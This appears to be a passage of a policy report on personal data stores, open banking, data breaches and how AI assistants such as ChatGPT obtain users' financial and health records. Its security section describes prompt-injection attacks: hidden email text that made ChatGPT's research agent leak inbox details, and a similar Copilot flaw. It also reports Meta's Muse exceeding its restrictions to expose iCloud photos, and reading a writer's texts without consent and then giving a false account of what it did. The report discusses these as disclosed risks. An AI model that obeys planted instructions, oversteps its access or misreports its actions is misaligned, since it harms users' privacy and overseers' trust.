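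User effort is the hardest explanation to test, because regulators tend to reduce it while changing other things. Until June 2025, Koreans who joined a MyData service had to select each bank and each product to link. The revised scheme lets them choose a whole sector, such as banking or insurance, and removes the limit of 50 institutions. It also lets them request all their financial assets at once, instead of requesting a list of accounts and then the details. Sign-ups rose by about 15% in the fourteen months to July 2026, compared with 40% in the fifteen months before the change. But sign-ups are a poor test, because the reform was meant to get people to link more institutions, and the published totals don't show whether they have.

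Under this reform, the renter would get her answer sooner, but the firm would receive her insurance and investment records along with the pay and rent records it needed. Regulators made the service easier to use by removing the choices that let users share less. Releasing only three totals from a pod would take her more effort than the old Korean procedure, which the government abolished because it was too burdensome. The Solid designs in the previous section propose software that would make the selection for her. This might avoid the problem, but no project has yet shown that it works for a large number of users.

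### A critique from 2012

*A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (2012), by Arvind Narayanan, Vincent Toubiana and three colleagues, predicted many of these difficulties. It examined why personal data stores and decentralised social networks had attracted so few users after more than a decade of attempts. It argued that the weaknesses lay partly in the idea itself, and that better software alone would not remove them.

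Some of their reasons are technical. Search, recommendations and the detection of spam and fraud work best when one organisation can see everyone's data together. Developers of separate programs also have to agree on formats, which is slow and tends to limit them to the features that everyone can support. Other reasons are economic, since a large host can store data more cheaply than thousands of small ones and a service becomes more useful as more people join. The researchers also thought that such systems require users to make more decisions than they want to. Finally, they noted that storing data yourself doesn't guarantee control over it, since a person may keep her records at home and still have no say over what a company does with the copy she sent.

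What has happened with pods since then supports them on most points. Uptake has stayed low, HealthVault closed, and the Korean regulator decided it had to reduce the number of choices. Their point about copies applies to both open banking and Solid.

Open banking is the main evidence against a pessimistic reading. It needed competing companies to use common formats, and regulators achieved this by ordering the largest banks to cooperate. Millions of people now use permissions and revocable tokens every month without having to understand them. However, open banking succeeded by leaving the data with the banks, which avoided the cost of building a new store and the need to persuade people to fill it. Its success therefore shows that user permission can spread, but is much weaker evidence about stores that users control.

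Bluesky, a social network that opened to the public in 2024, is a closer test. It keeps each account's posts in a "personal data server", and users can move their posts to another host without losing their followers. It had about 40 million accounts by late 2025, far more than any decentralised network of 2012 achieved. But the company that makes Bluesky hosts most of those accounts itself, as one would expect from the argument about economies of scale. The design lets people leave a host, but it doesn't limit who reads their posts, which are public.

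A language model can make sense of a bank statement or a medical letter in almost any layout, so a personal data store full of mismatched files is more useful than it was in 2012, and agreement on formats matters less. An AI assistant also becomes more helpful with each source it can read, which gives people a stronger reason to fill a store than Google Health or Money Dashboard did, but also encourages them to let the assistant read everything in it.

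## What security failures have there been?

Giving an assistant access to everything in a person's store also increases what an intruder can learn. Failures have occurred at all four points in the chain: the data holder, the intermediary, the recipient and the user's own computer. Data holders have lost the most records. Failures at intermediaries have affected the most organisations, because one intermediary's credentials can give access to all its clients' systems. Assistants have added a kind of failure that requires no stolen password or token, because text written by a stranger can be enough to make an assistant send out data it is allowed to read.

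### Data holders

In 2019 an intruder exploited a badly configured firewall at Capital One, an American bank, and copied the records of about 106 million credit card customers and applicants. A regulator fined the bank $80 million, and the bank later paid $190 million to settle a class action. Neither open banking nor a pod would have prevented the breach, since the bank keeps its own records under both.

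Data holders also lose data through contractors. In September 2024 the South Korean bank Woori gave customer data to an outside developer building a platform for NFTs, a type of digital collectible. The developer should have destroyed the data when the project ended, Asia Economy reports, but one of its employees kept it. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, adds that a link to the files was posted on a programmers' site in September 2025 and that the two companies noticed only on 30 June 2026. They then blocked the link and notified the privacy regulator. The data was exposed without a break-in, through a copy that was no longer needed. A budgeting app can likewise be left with a copy of a customer's data after the customer withdraws consent.

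### Intermediaries

In the largest case against a data aggregator, customers accused Plaid of using their bank logins to harvest and sell detailed financial data without their consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Plaid to Pay $58 Million to Settle Data Privacy Class Action* (2022). A federal court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2022. Courthouse News reports that about 98 million people were eligible, so each would have received about 59 cents if everyone had claimed. The judge rejected objections that this was too little, reasoning that nobody had lost money out of pocket.

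Vixio's *US Judge Approves Plaid Privacy Suit Settlement* (2022) reports that Plaid also agreed to delete a large amount of data and change how it manages the rest. For anyone worried about what a company knows, the deletion mattered more than the 59 cents. The settlement left the accusations unproven. Orrick's *Court grants final approval of privacy class action settlement* (2022), a law firm's summary, notes that the court called the claim under California's anti-phishing law "relatively untested".

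C&M Software, a Brazilian firm, connects about two dozen small financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems, including Pix, which handles instant payments. On 30 June 2025, thieves used clients' credentials to reach the reserve accounts that institutions keep at the central bank to settle payments with one another. One victim, BMP, told Reuters that the thieves had entered its account and those of five other institutions (Ayres, 2025). Police say a C&M employee sold the thieves his login, for about $2,700 according to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. C&M blamed the theft on people being manipulated into giving up credentials and denied that its systems were flawed.

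The size of the loss is uncertain. Associated Press' *Police in Brazil arrest suspect over $100M banking hack* (2025) reports a police figure of more than 540 million reais, about $100 million, from a single institution. LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America, lists estimates from 400 million to 3 billion reais, including a preliminary central bank figure of 800 million from eight institutions. An official told Reuters that the total did not reach the billions, so 800 million is the most plausible estimate. Police froze 270 million reais, and the institutions' customers lost nothing. The central bank ordered C&M to disconnect the institutions it served, so even firms that had lost no money were cut off.

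C&M handled payments, not personal records, but it resembled a data aggregator because it acted for many clients and one employee's login was enough to reach several of them. The theft of tokens from Salesloft, an American sales software company, shows the same weakness in a service that handles data. Salesloft's product Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, connects to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, says intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the access tokens that linked Drift to other services.

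Google researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the thieves exported large volumes of records from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August, then searched them for passwords and for keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Salesforce's servers accepted the thieves' tokens because the tokens were valid, not because of a flaw in Salesforce.

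Tokens did limit some of the damage. The thieves also used Drift's tokens to read email at a few companies, but Larsen and colleagues found that the tokens opened only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce then cancelled every Drift token in one step, without any company having to change a password, but not until 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began. As Krebs on Security (2025) points out, Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect the app without telling them that tokens had been stolen. The people described in the stolen records had even less protection, since most had probably never heard of Drift and none had a permission of their own to withdraw.

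### Recipients

Naver Financial, the payments arm of South Korea's largest internet portal, showed some customers' financial data to other customers on 28 December 2021, the first day of its MyData service. *MyData services in trouble* (Park, 2021) reports that the fault occurred during a system update and let other customers see about 100 people's bank, securities and card accounts and past transactions. Naver Financial apologised, considered compensation and denied exposing names or phone numbers. Asia Economy's *Naver Financial, MyData Customer Information Leak* reports that the company blocked access once it noticed the fault and said it had found no further harm.

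The fault was small, but other apps had similar ones. Asia Economy's *The Paradox of One App* describes a leak at about the same time in the Hana financial group's MyData service, after its system became overloaded. Kim's *Samsung's Financial App Monimo Faces Personal Data Leak* reports that in April 2022, four days after launch, Samsung's Monimo app showed users the securities account details of 344 other people, this time including names. Monimo combined services from four Samsung companies, and people in the industry blamed the difficulty of joining separate systems. This risk is inherent in apps designed to combine many sources, and an assistant that reads from a dozen services has the same engineering problem.

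A breach can expose more data when the recipient has kept data too long. Duo, a Korean matchmaking company, asked members for proof of their assets and income. The files stolen in a breach included those documents and members' religion, weight and marital history. Asia Economy's *Revealing Real Estate and Account Balances for Marriage* reports that Duo had also kept the records of people who had left, and of others whose five-year retention period had ended.

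### Users

People who run an assistant on their own machine have to secure it themselves. In early 2026, many people installed OpenClaw, a free AI agent once called Moltbot that connects to the owner's messaging accounts. Modat, a security company, scanned the internet for it and found exposed copies in 53 countries. It counted 1,487 machines that anyone could detect, although only a fraction of them had a control panel open to the public. In several cases, an open folder held the credentials needed to impersonate the agent.

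Some people downloaded a fake version of OpenClaw that stole their data. Huntress, another security company, found criminals offering the fake installer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Bing's AI search recommended it first to people looking for a Windows version. Modat and Huntress both sell protection against such problems, and neither finding includes a count of people who lost data. The findings show that ordinary users make these mistakes, but not how often.

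| Where | Incident | Affected | Loss or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data holder | Capital One, 2019 | About 106 million people | $80 million fine, $190 million settlement |
| Intermediary | Plaid, settled 2022 | About 98 million people, by the plaintiffs' account | $58 million, data deleted |
| Intermediary | C&M Software, June 2025 | At least six institutions | More than 540 million reais, partly frozen |
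| Intermediary | Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Over 700 organisations, potentially | Records copied, all tokens cancelled |
| Recipient | Naver Financial, December 2021 | About 100 people | Access blocked, apology |
| Recipient | Samsung Monimo, April 2022 | 344 people | Account details seen by other users |
| User | Self-run OpenClaw agents, 2026 | 1,487 machines visible online | No count of losses |

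### Assistants that follow a stranger's instructions

A language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email or a web page for an assistant to read, a technique called prompt injection.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware showed that an email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak personal details from a user's inbox. The email contained instructions in text too faint for a person to notice. When the user asked the agent, which had permission to read Gmail, to go through recent messages, it also read the hidden text, which told it to collect personal details from other emails and add them to a web address that the attacker controlled. Opening that address sent the data to the attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security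 software on the user's own network could not detect it. Radware told OpenAI in June, and OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it in September. That summer, the security company Aim Security disclosed a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, which a single email could trigger without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

Permissions offer little defence here, because the assistant was allowed to read the inbox. Simon Willison, who had earlier made ChatGPT print its profile of him, argues that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. A user-held architecture could at least limit the access to private data. If the renter had released only three totals, a successful attack through that connection would have leaked only those totals. Bank data can also contain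 a stranger's text, since anyone can send her a small payment with a message in the reference field. That field is short, which makes an attack harder, and the basic version of British transaction data leaves it out.

Meta's agent Muse is the largest test so far of an assistant with broad access to its users' accounts. Users choose which apps it can connect to, such as email, health or payments, and can withdraw access. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centre. A second agent checks planned actions and sometimes asks the user to approve them. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Reuters that the company had delayed the April launch to make Muse more secure and that it now met "the minimum bar".

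Paul had also seen internal posts, some written that week, in which staff reported serious flaws. In one test, an employee asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it bypassed its restrictions and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. Meta did not comment on the incidents. It launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and on the same day published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a long account of Muse's safeguards meant to help people judge how far to trust it.

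By 22 September an outside researcher had reported another flaw, which Meta had neither patched nor commented on, according to *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Three days later The Information described a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. According to Reuters' summary of that report, *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), the flaw was reported through Meta's reward programme for security researchers, and Meta responded by adding a clearer warning to the product. The Information called the flaw previously undisclosed, so it is probably not the one reported by 22 September. A warning leaves the decision about whether the risk is acceptable to users, who are poorly placed to assess it.

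The best-documented leak came from a Muse feature that let users share a conversation through a link. Each link contained the chat's title and a random identifier. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that both could appear in searchable records of internet addresses, so nobody had to guess the identifier. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that researchers opened 6,800 conversations, some containing internal company documents. The security company Claroc had reported the problem on 8 October, and Meta had suspended sharing by 20 October. AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026) reports that Claroc found no sign that criminals had used the pages, but that the titles may survive in historical address records,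 where Meta cannot delete them.

*Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November researchers described a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats. In TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, a journalist reports finding that Muse had gone through text messages without consent and then gave a false account of what it was doing. That is one person's experience, but it matches the iCloud test, in which the assistant also went beyond its restrictions without any attacker. The other reports on Muse describe what researchers and staff could do, and none documents a theft by criminals.

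### Fraud and official counts

Industry bodies and regulators measure stolen money more carefully than stolen data. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reported about £1.17 billion in fraud losses for 2024. About £722 million of this was unauthorised, much of it on cards, and £451 million came from scams in which the victim approved the payment. British open banking payments mostly use the same system as other instant transfers, and UK Finance counts them together, so its totals can't be used to tell whether paying through an app is safer than paying by card or by ordinary transfer.

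For the first half of 2023, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put fraud at about 3 cents per €100 spent by card and about a tenth of a cent per €100 sent by bank transfer. Open banking payments are bank transfers, but this thirtyfold difference is only a rough guide to how their risk compares with that of cards. Companies move enormous sums by transfer, which lowers the transfer rate, and a shopper's payment to an unfamiliar merchant is riskier than a payroll run.

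The design blocks some kinds of fraud. A customer who pays through open banking gives the merchant no card number, so a thief who breaks into the merchant's systems finds no card details to reuse. It does less against scams, because a person tricked into paying will approve the payment. Fraud rates also don't measure loss of privacy, the harm that matters most for assistants. Nobody loses money when an app reads a record of payments to a therapist, so fraud totals don't include it.

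Regulators' counts of data breaches also have gaps. Australia's privacy regulator received 1,113 breach notifications in 2024, while South Korea's received a little over 300, although South Korea has almost twice as many people. The difference probably reflects reporting rules more than security. Korean firms generally have to report a leak only if it affects at least 1,000 people, involves especially sensitive data or results from hacking, so a fault like Naver Financial's might not be counted. Both totals cover all kinds of organisations and don't separately count firms that received data with a customer's permission.

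### One large store or many small ones

Few breaches of Solid pods or similar stores are publicly known, but these stores have been used on too small a scale for that to be reassuring. Suppose each company that hosts them has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, and ten companies operate for five years. We would expect one breach over those 50 company-years, but the chance of seeing none would be 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36%. Even at 6% a year, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Breaches at small hosts are also less likely to become known. Under European law, someone who keeps her own records on a home server for personal use has no duty to report a break-in, and she may never notice one.

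Supporters of scattered storage argue that it gives thieves less to steal in any one breach. Splitting data among many stores does make a catastrophic breach much less likely, but it doesn't reduce the average loss if each store is as likely to be breached as a single large one. If a million people's records sit in one store with a 1% chance of a breach each year, an average of 10,000 people a year have their records stolen, though in most years nobody does and in a bad year all million do. If those records are split among 1,000 stores of 1,000 people, each also with a 1% chance, the average is still 10,000 a year, spread over about ten small breaches. If small hosts are three times as likely to be breached, the average triples to 30,000.

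Whether scattering data lowers the average depends on how attackers and hosts behave. A smaller prize should attract fewer skilled attackers. Salesloft and C&M support this, since attackers spent months on the first and paid a bribe to get into the second because each gave access to many organisations. But a single scan by Modat found exposed agents in 53 countries, so being small did not hide them. Attackers can also automate their work, which reduces the advantage of making them break in a thousand times. And if the thousand stores all run the same software, one flaw in it could open them all, as a flaw in a single central store would.

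Storing bank records in a pod also adds a place to attack without removing one, because the bank keeps its own copy. If the bank, the pod host and the app each have a 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one of them leaks the renter's payments is about 3%, compared with 2% without the pod. A pod may hold health records and messages as well as bank statements, so breaking into it would reveal more about each person than breaking into the bank. Pods compare better for photographs or a diary that no company needs to hold, because a pod can replace a copy instead of adding one.

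The evidence on self-run agents counts more against amateur administration than against scattered storage. With a phone's health app, the phone maker sends security updates and encrypts the storage by default, so the owner does little more than set a passcode. Schneier suggests that specialists run the personal stores, which would supply similar expertise. But if most people chose the same few hosts, their records would again be in a few large stores, and a thief could get many people's records by breaking into one.

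## What did open banking do to competition and borrowers?

Customers who share their bank records accept the risk of extra copies, and regulators promised them more competition in return. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2021) collected the reasons governments gave for their open banking policies. Nearly all regulators (97%) named innovation as a goal, 82% named competition, and 29% named bringing more people into the financial system. There is fairly good evidence that new firms and lenders entered the market. The gains to borrowers were uneven, and in theory a customer who refuses to share data can end up worse off than without open banking.

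### Investment in start-ups

Babina and colleagues built a database of government policy on open banking in 168 countries, which together produce more than 99% of the world's output. By October 2021, 80 governments had taken at least some steps towards open banking, and 49 of them had adopted their main policies. Among those that had settled the details, 88% required banks to share data, but only 18% required the firms receiving it to share theirs in return.

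The researchers then tested whether more venture capital went to financial technology ("fintech") start-ups after a country adopted open banking. Because countries adopted it at different times, the researchers could compare the change in a country that had just adopted it with the change over the same years in countries that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of a fintech boom that lifts every country at once. The comparison covers 21 countries with good investment records from 2011 to 2021.

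After countries adopted open banking, the number of fintech deals rose by about 36%, and the money invested more than doubled. For a typical country, which had 19 deals a year worth $89 million, that meant about 7 more deals and $125 million more investment a year. Before adoption, investment had not been growing faster in the adopting countries than elsewhere. The increase appeared in lending, payments and several other kinds of fintech, but not in cryptocurrency companies, which have little use for bank records. These checks make it more likely that the policy caused the increase.

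The 21 countries amount to fewer separate cases, though, because about half of them adopted open banking under the same European directive. The analysis therefore weights those countries as one. Venture investment also shows only what investors expected, and many providers have since left the British market, which suggests that some of those investments failed.

### Loans to businesses and consumers

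A British rule with a sharp cutoff gives better evidence about borrowers. Since 2017, the nine largest banks have had to share a business customer's account records with other lenders if the customer agrees and has annual sales below £25 million. A firm with sales of £24 million is much like one with £26 million, but only the smaller one can use the scheme. Babina and colleagues compared firms with sales between £10 million and £25 million to firms with sales between £25 million and £40 million, over the three years before and after the scheme began. British lenders register their claims on a borrower's assets, so the researchers could see when a firm borrowed from a lender it had not used in the previous three years.

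In an average year, 5.3% of the firms found a new lender. Eligibility for the scheme raised that rate by 1.36 percentage points, or about a quarter. The effect came entirely from customers of the nine banks that had to share data, as one would expect if sharing caused it. The effect was clear only for nonbank lenders, and interest costs also fell for eligible firms that found one.

Firms that had no lender before the scheme had no measurable gain from it. A firm whose account shows that it is a safe borrower has probably already borrowed from its own bank, so the records mostly help firms that lenders already trusted. These results cover secured loans to firms much larger than a corner shop, and smaller businesses might fare differently.

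Nam (2023) studied consumer loan applications at Auxmoney, a German online lender that let applicants choose whether to share their bank data. Applicants with low credit scores were more willing to share. Sharing raised the chance of approval by up to 9 percentage points and cut the interest rate by up to 2 percentage points. Approval chances rose most for people with low scores, while interest rates fell most for people with high scores.

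Nam also found that people who shared their records defaulted less often afterwards, which suggests that the records gave the lender useful information. But applicants chose whether to share, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who agrees. Nam warns that lenders could also use the records to identify borrowers who will accept a higher price.

### The £43 billion estimate

The industry's own estimate of the benefits is much larger. Open Banking Limited's *Unlocking the everyday* (2026), with analysis by the accounting firm EY, estimates that open banking has already delivered £8.3 billion in value to Britain, including about £2 billion in the latest year. It projects £7.4 billion a year after five years and up to £43 billion a year at full adoption.

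The academic studies compared people or firms that shared data, or could share it, with others that didn't or couldn't. EY instead multiplied the number of people who might use a service by the amount each might save and by the share it estimated were using the service. It estimated these shares because there are no public figures on how many people use each service, and it described them as "directional insight". Open Banking Limited calls the adoption assumptions conservative.

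Accounting makes up £6.2 billion of the £8.3 billion. EY assumed that a small business saves an hour of bookkeeping a week, worth £12.71 at the national living wage, or £661 a year. Across 5.5 million businesses, that gives £3.6 billion a year at full adoption. An hour a week is plausible, but EY credits open banking with the whole saving, even though owners could already load bank statements into accounting software as files.

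The £43 billion depends on bolder assumptions. Credit and debt management accounts for £18 billion of it, including £17.1 billion from a single item. For small-business loans, EY assumes that lenders would approve 14% of the applications they now reject, at about £14,000 each, and counts the £570 million lent as the benefit. Businesses have to repay the loans, so they gain only what the money earns them beyond the cost of borrowing. EY also assumes that savers would move a quarter of £610 billion in cash into investments that earn 6% instead of 2.11%. This adds £5.9 billion a year, with no deduction for the risk of losing money.

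Quinn points out in *Open Banking’s £43Bn Potential Comes With Caveats* that some of these sums are small per person. Cancelling unused subscriptions would save £16.63 a year, and only if people cancelled all of them. Moving idle money into savings accounts would earn £32.79. The academic results support EY's view that data sharing helps some borrowers, but they are not evidence for a figure like £43 billion.

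### How sharing can make loans dearer

EY's estimate leaves out borrowers who end up worse off. In *Open Banking* (2022), He, Huang and Zhou use a mathematical model to show how data sharing could raise interest rates, even for people who always repay.

The model has one bank and one fintech lender. Some borrowers always repay and the others never do. Each lender tests every applicant, passing all the reliable borrowers but catching only some of the unreliable ones. The lenders then make offers, and the borrower takes the cheaper one. Before open banking, the bank has the better test because it holds the account records. When a borrower shares those records, the fintech can combine them with better software and other data, and its test may become much better than the bank's.

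A lender that wins a customer may have won only because its rival turned her down, a problem economists call the winner's curse. The risk grows as a lender's test gets worse relative to its rival's, so the weaker lender sometimes makes no offer even to people who pass its test. The stronger lender can then charge more. Borrowers therefore do best when the two tests are about equally good. Sharing data helps them if it brings the fintech up to the bank's level, and can hurt them if it takes the fintech far beyond it.

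The inputs in this example are invented, and the results come from the formulas of He and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 people each want to borrow $1,000 for a year, and 800 will repay while 200 won't. The law caps interest at 36%, and lenders can raise money at no cost. The bank's test catches 40% of the people who won't repay, and the fintech's test catches 35%. Because the tests are nearly equal, the lenders compete hard. The fintech makes an offer to about 75% of the people who pass its test, and a reliable borrower pays 21.1% interest on average.

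Now suppose everyone shares their bank records and the fintech catches 90% of the people who won't repay. The bank still misses 120 of those 200 people. The fintech has turned away 108 of the 120, and those 108 will accept any offer from the bank, while reliable borrowers will accept only if the bank's offer is cheaper than the fintech's. To protect itself, the bank makes offers to only 61% of the people who pass its test. With less competition, a reliable borrower pays 23.2% on average, although the lenders know more about her than before. If sharing had enabled the fintech to catch only 45%, she would have paid 20.1%.

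### When refusing counts against the borrower

In the model, a right to refuse to share data doesn't fully protect borrowers from worse deals, because lenders can see who refused. Reliable borrowers have nothing to fear from an accurate test, so they are more willing to share than unreliable ones, and lenders treat a refusal as a bad sign. Some reliable borrowers refuse only because they value their privacy, but lenders can't tell them apart from unreliable ones.

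Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in the example refuse on principle, and 40 of them are reliable. The other 760 reliable borrowers all share their data. The remaining 190 unreliable borrowers can either share their data and face an accurate test, or refuse and face the suspicion that comes with refusing. They settle where neither choice is better for them, with 176 sharing and 14 refusing. The people who refused now include 40 who will repay and 24 who won't, so three in eight are defaulters, compared with one in five among all applicants.

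The fintech can't lend to this group at a profit. The bank catches about 10 of the 24 defaulters and loses about $14,400 on the rest. At the maximum rate of 36%, the 40 reliable borrowers pay $14,400 in interest, so the bank only breaks even, and it turns about a quarter of them away. If the renter is one of the 40, she always repays, but she doesn't want a lender to see her payments to a therapist. To borrow $1,000 for a deposit, she would have paid about $211 in interest before open banking. Now she would pay $360 or get no loan.

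| Invented example | Nobody shares | Everyone shares | Each borrower chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate, reliable borrower who shares | Not applicable | 23.2% | 21.9% |
| Rate, reliable borrower who doesn't share | 21.1% on average | Not applicable | 36%, if she gets a loan |
| Loans to people who won't repay | 159 | 86 | 89 |
| Lenders' combined profit | $10,000 | $100,000 | $88,000 |

In this example, all borrowers are worse off when each person chooses for herself, and only the lenders gain. Part of their gain comes from a real improvement, because they lend less to people who won't repay.

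Open banking leaves all borrowers worse off only under special conditions. In the example, reliable borrowers who share their data are better off once more than about 75 of the 1,000 people refuse on principle. He et al. add that the harm to all borrowers disappears if several fintechs have similarly good tests, though it can persist if one is a giant technology company and the rest are small.

The penalty for refusing to share data is harder to remove. If 300 people refused on principle, 240 of them reliable, more unreliable borrowers would also refuse in order to hide their records, until the bank again only just broke even on the group at the maximum rate of 36%. The renter would still pay that rate, partly because of what other people had chosen to share.

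Babina and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which new lenders can enter the market. Lenders still charge slightly more to people who refuse to share their bank data, but the extra competition more than makes up for it, even for the riskiest borrowers. This result depends on attitudes to privacy. The researchers matched the model to Britain, where many people dislike sharing this data, so lenders can conclude little from a refusal. If that dislike fell below about 85% of its British level, some borrowers would be worse off.

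The two models differ mainly in how many strong lenders compete and how many people refuse to share data for reasons unrelated to credit. At the German lender that Nam studied, the vast majority of applicants who shared a credit report would not share their bank data, so the lender can't have learned much from a refusal. Nam also found signs that better borrowers were more likely to share, as both models predict, although the evidence was weak for the riskiest applicants. The willingness of people with low credit scores to share does not contradict this, because the models compare borrowers with similar scores.

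While many people refuse to share their data, few are seriously harmed by refusing. As sharing becomes normal, the people who still refuse will stand out more, even if their reasons haven't changed. Individual choices also won't reliably prevent harmful sharing. In the model in *Open Banking* (Dosis and Lashkarbolookie, 2025), borrowers always gain when a fintech gets better information about them, so they keep sharing even when society as a whole loses.

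### Advice and credit

People who refuse to share their bank data lose less when firms use such data for advice than when they use it for lending. In Babina and colleagues' model, everyone gains when firms use bank data to give financial advice, including people who share nothing, because more advisers compete for their business. An adviser uses the records to find out what a customer needs, and has no reason to charge her more for being a risky borrower. In a February 2020 survey of British consumers, 8.6% used open banking for advice and 5.5% for credit.

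The renter's question about a more expensive apartment is a request for advice. If she gives an AI assistant three totals and keeps her bank records to herself, she gets a less detailed answer, but she doesn't pay a higher interest rate. Withholding the records could hurt her if the assistant also helps to decide whether she gets something. If ChatGPT submitted a credit card application for her, as OpenAI hopes it will, the lender could notice that most applicants had attached their bank records and infer that her finances were worse than theirs. A landlord could infer the same if nine out of ten applicants had sent proof of income and she hadn't.

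A user-held architecture can't stop a lender or landlord from drawing conclusions when a person withholds their records. A pod could hide whether a particular file exists, but a lender can assume that an applicant has a bank account. A law could forbid lenders to charge people more for refusing to share their records. Unless it also forbade discounts for sharing, lenders could raise the standard rate and offer a discount to everyone who agreed, and people who refused would pay the same penalty.

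## How do assistants obtain users' data now?

Assistant developers obtain users' data in four ways. The user can type it in, as the renter does with her three totals. The assistant can also reuse memories it saved from earlier conversations, fetch records through a connector, or act as an agent that logs in to the user's accounts with their password. Only connectors work like open banking, where another company checks for permission before it releases any data.

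### What users type and what the assistant remembers

More people give assistants their data by typing it into a chat than in any other way. When OpenAI launched its bank connections in May 2026, it said that more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and similar matters. More than 300 million people a week ask it about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). What these people type goes directly to OpenAI, so no bank or pod server could refuse to release it.

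People also upload documents, which usually contain more than the question requires. ChatGPT's Tax Checkup, which estimates an American's income tax, may ask for a pay stub. The renter's would show not only her pay but also her employer and perhaps her health insurance and pension contributions. ChatGPT extracts information from the document and tries to remove Social Security numbers before the model receives it, so the model reads less than the company stores. OpenAI warns that this protection doesn't apply to files uploaded in other conversations. The tax estimate remains even if she deletes the pay stub.

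Memories save users from typing the same thing twice. If ChatGPT saved a financial memory in March that the renter splits the rent, it could still use that memory in June, when she may have forgotten mentioning it. She can read and delete her memories, or open a temporary chat, where ChatGPT doesn't create memories or read her connected accounts.

### Finances in ChatGPT

On 15 May 2026, OpenAI opened Finances, its tool for connecting bank accounts, to Americans on Pro, its highest subscription tier. It added Plus subscribers on 25 June and now offers the tool to free users too. Dylan Lerner, a banking analyst quoted in American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, said that an assistant without the connection had to ask about every dollar of a person's finances, and that the connection removes most of that effort. The effort had also limited what OpenAI received,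 because few people would type out a year of payments.

The data comes from Plaid, which supplies the bank records, and Experian, a credit bureau, which supplies a credit report and score each month. The report covers the user's borrowing, credit limits, payment history and recent inquiries by lenders. A user can connect either one without the other. To connect Experian, she proves her identity on the bureau's own form, so she doesn't have to type her identifying details into the chat.

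Plaid does some of the interpretation before OpenAI receives the records. In *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance*, Plaid's chief technology officer, Will Robinson (2026), explains that banks' descriptions of payments are often cryptic, so Plaid uses a model to identify each payment's merchant and context. He reports that the model classifies income 48% more accurately. Plaid trained it on de-identified data from across its network, so people who connected a budgeting app years ago may have helped improve the labels OpenAI now gets.

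Finances cannot take financial actions such as paying bills, making trades or filing taxes. OpenAI notes that separate plugins from other companies may be able to do more, including placing trades. The limits on Finances protect the renter's money, but they restrict only actions, so they don't reduce what OpenAI learns.

If she connects both sources, OpenAI's systems start reading her data before she asks about the apartment. ChatGPT may analyse her recent activity as soon as the accounts sync, then show her a summary and charts of her spending, subscriptions and upcoming bills. At two payments a day, six months of history comes to about 360 records.

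Disconnecting a bank in ChatGPT is more effective than deleting the data at Plaid, which leaves ChatGPT's copy in place. When a user disconnects her bank, OpenAI and Plaid both delete the data tied to that connection within 30 days, though Plaid may keep some information where the law permits. If she disconnects Experian, OpenAI deletes her credit report within 30 days. She has to delete her chat history and financial memories separately.

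ChatGPT could also infer more from the credit report. Experian's alerts cover new inquiries, new accounts and new addresses. If a landlord's credit check showed up as an inquiry, ChatGPT could work out that she was applying for apartments. A new address would show that she had moved, even if she never mentioned it.

Training follows her general ChatGPT setting, so OpenAI treats a conversation that quotes her bank records in the same way as one about recipes.

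### Medical records

OpenAI made stricter promises about medical records. It announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, at first for a small group of users (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). b.well connects the records of American hospitals and doctors, a role similar to Plaid's for banks. b.well (2026) says it lets users authorise access to their records from within ChatGPT. Users can also connect the health apps on their phones.

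In January, Health was a separate space within ChatGPT. OpenAI promised that health information and memories from that space would never enter other chats, and that it would not train its models on Health conversations.

OpenAI dropped the separation in July, when it began opening Health to all American adults. More than 70% of the early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate space, and OpenAI concluded that moving there was unnecessary. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation. By default it asks each time, but the user can choose "always allow".

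The promise about training now depends on whether a conversation uses connected records, not on whether it happens in Health. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models on connected records or on conversations that use them, whatever the user's setting, and doesn't use them to target ads. Other health conversations follow the user's general training setting. If the renter had typed in Health in January that she takes an antidepressant, OpenAI would not have trained on it. Now it may, unless she has opted out or the conversation also uses her connected records. A user who connects her hospital records gets firmer protection from training than one who describes the same diagnosis in her own words.

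Memories can also outlast ChatGPT's connection to a user's medical records. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from the records, but it can create them from health conversations. If it explained a lab result to the user, the result could become a memory and remain after the user disconnected the records.

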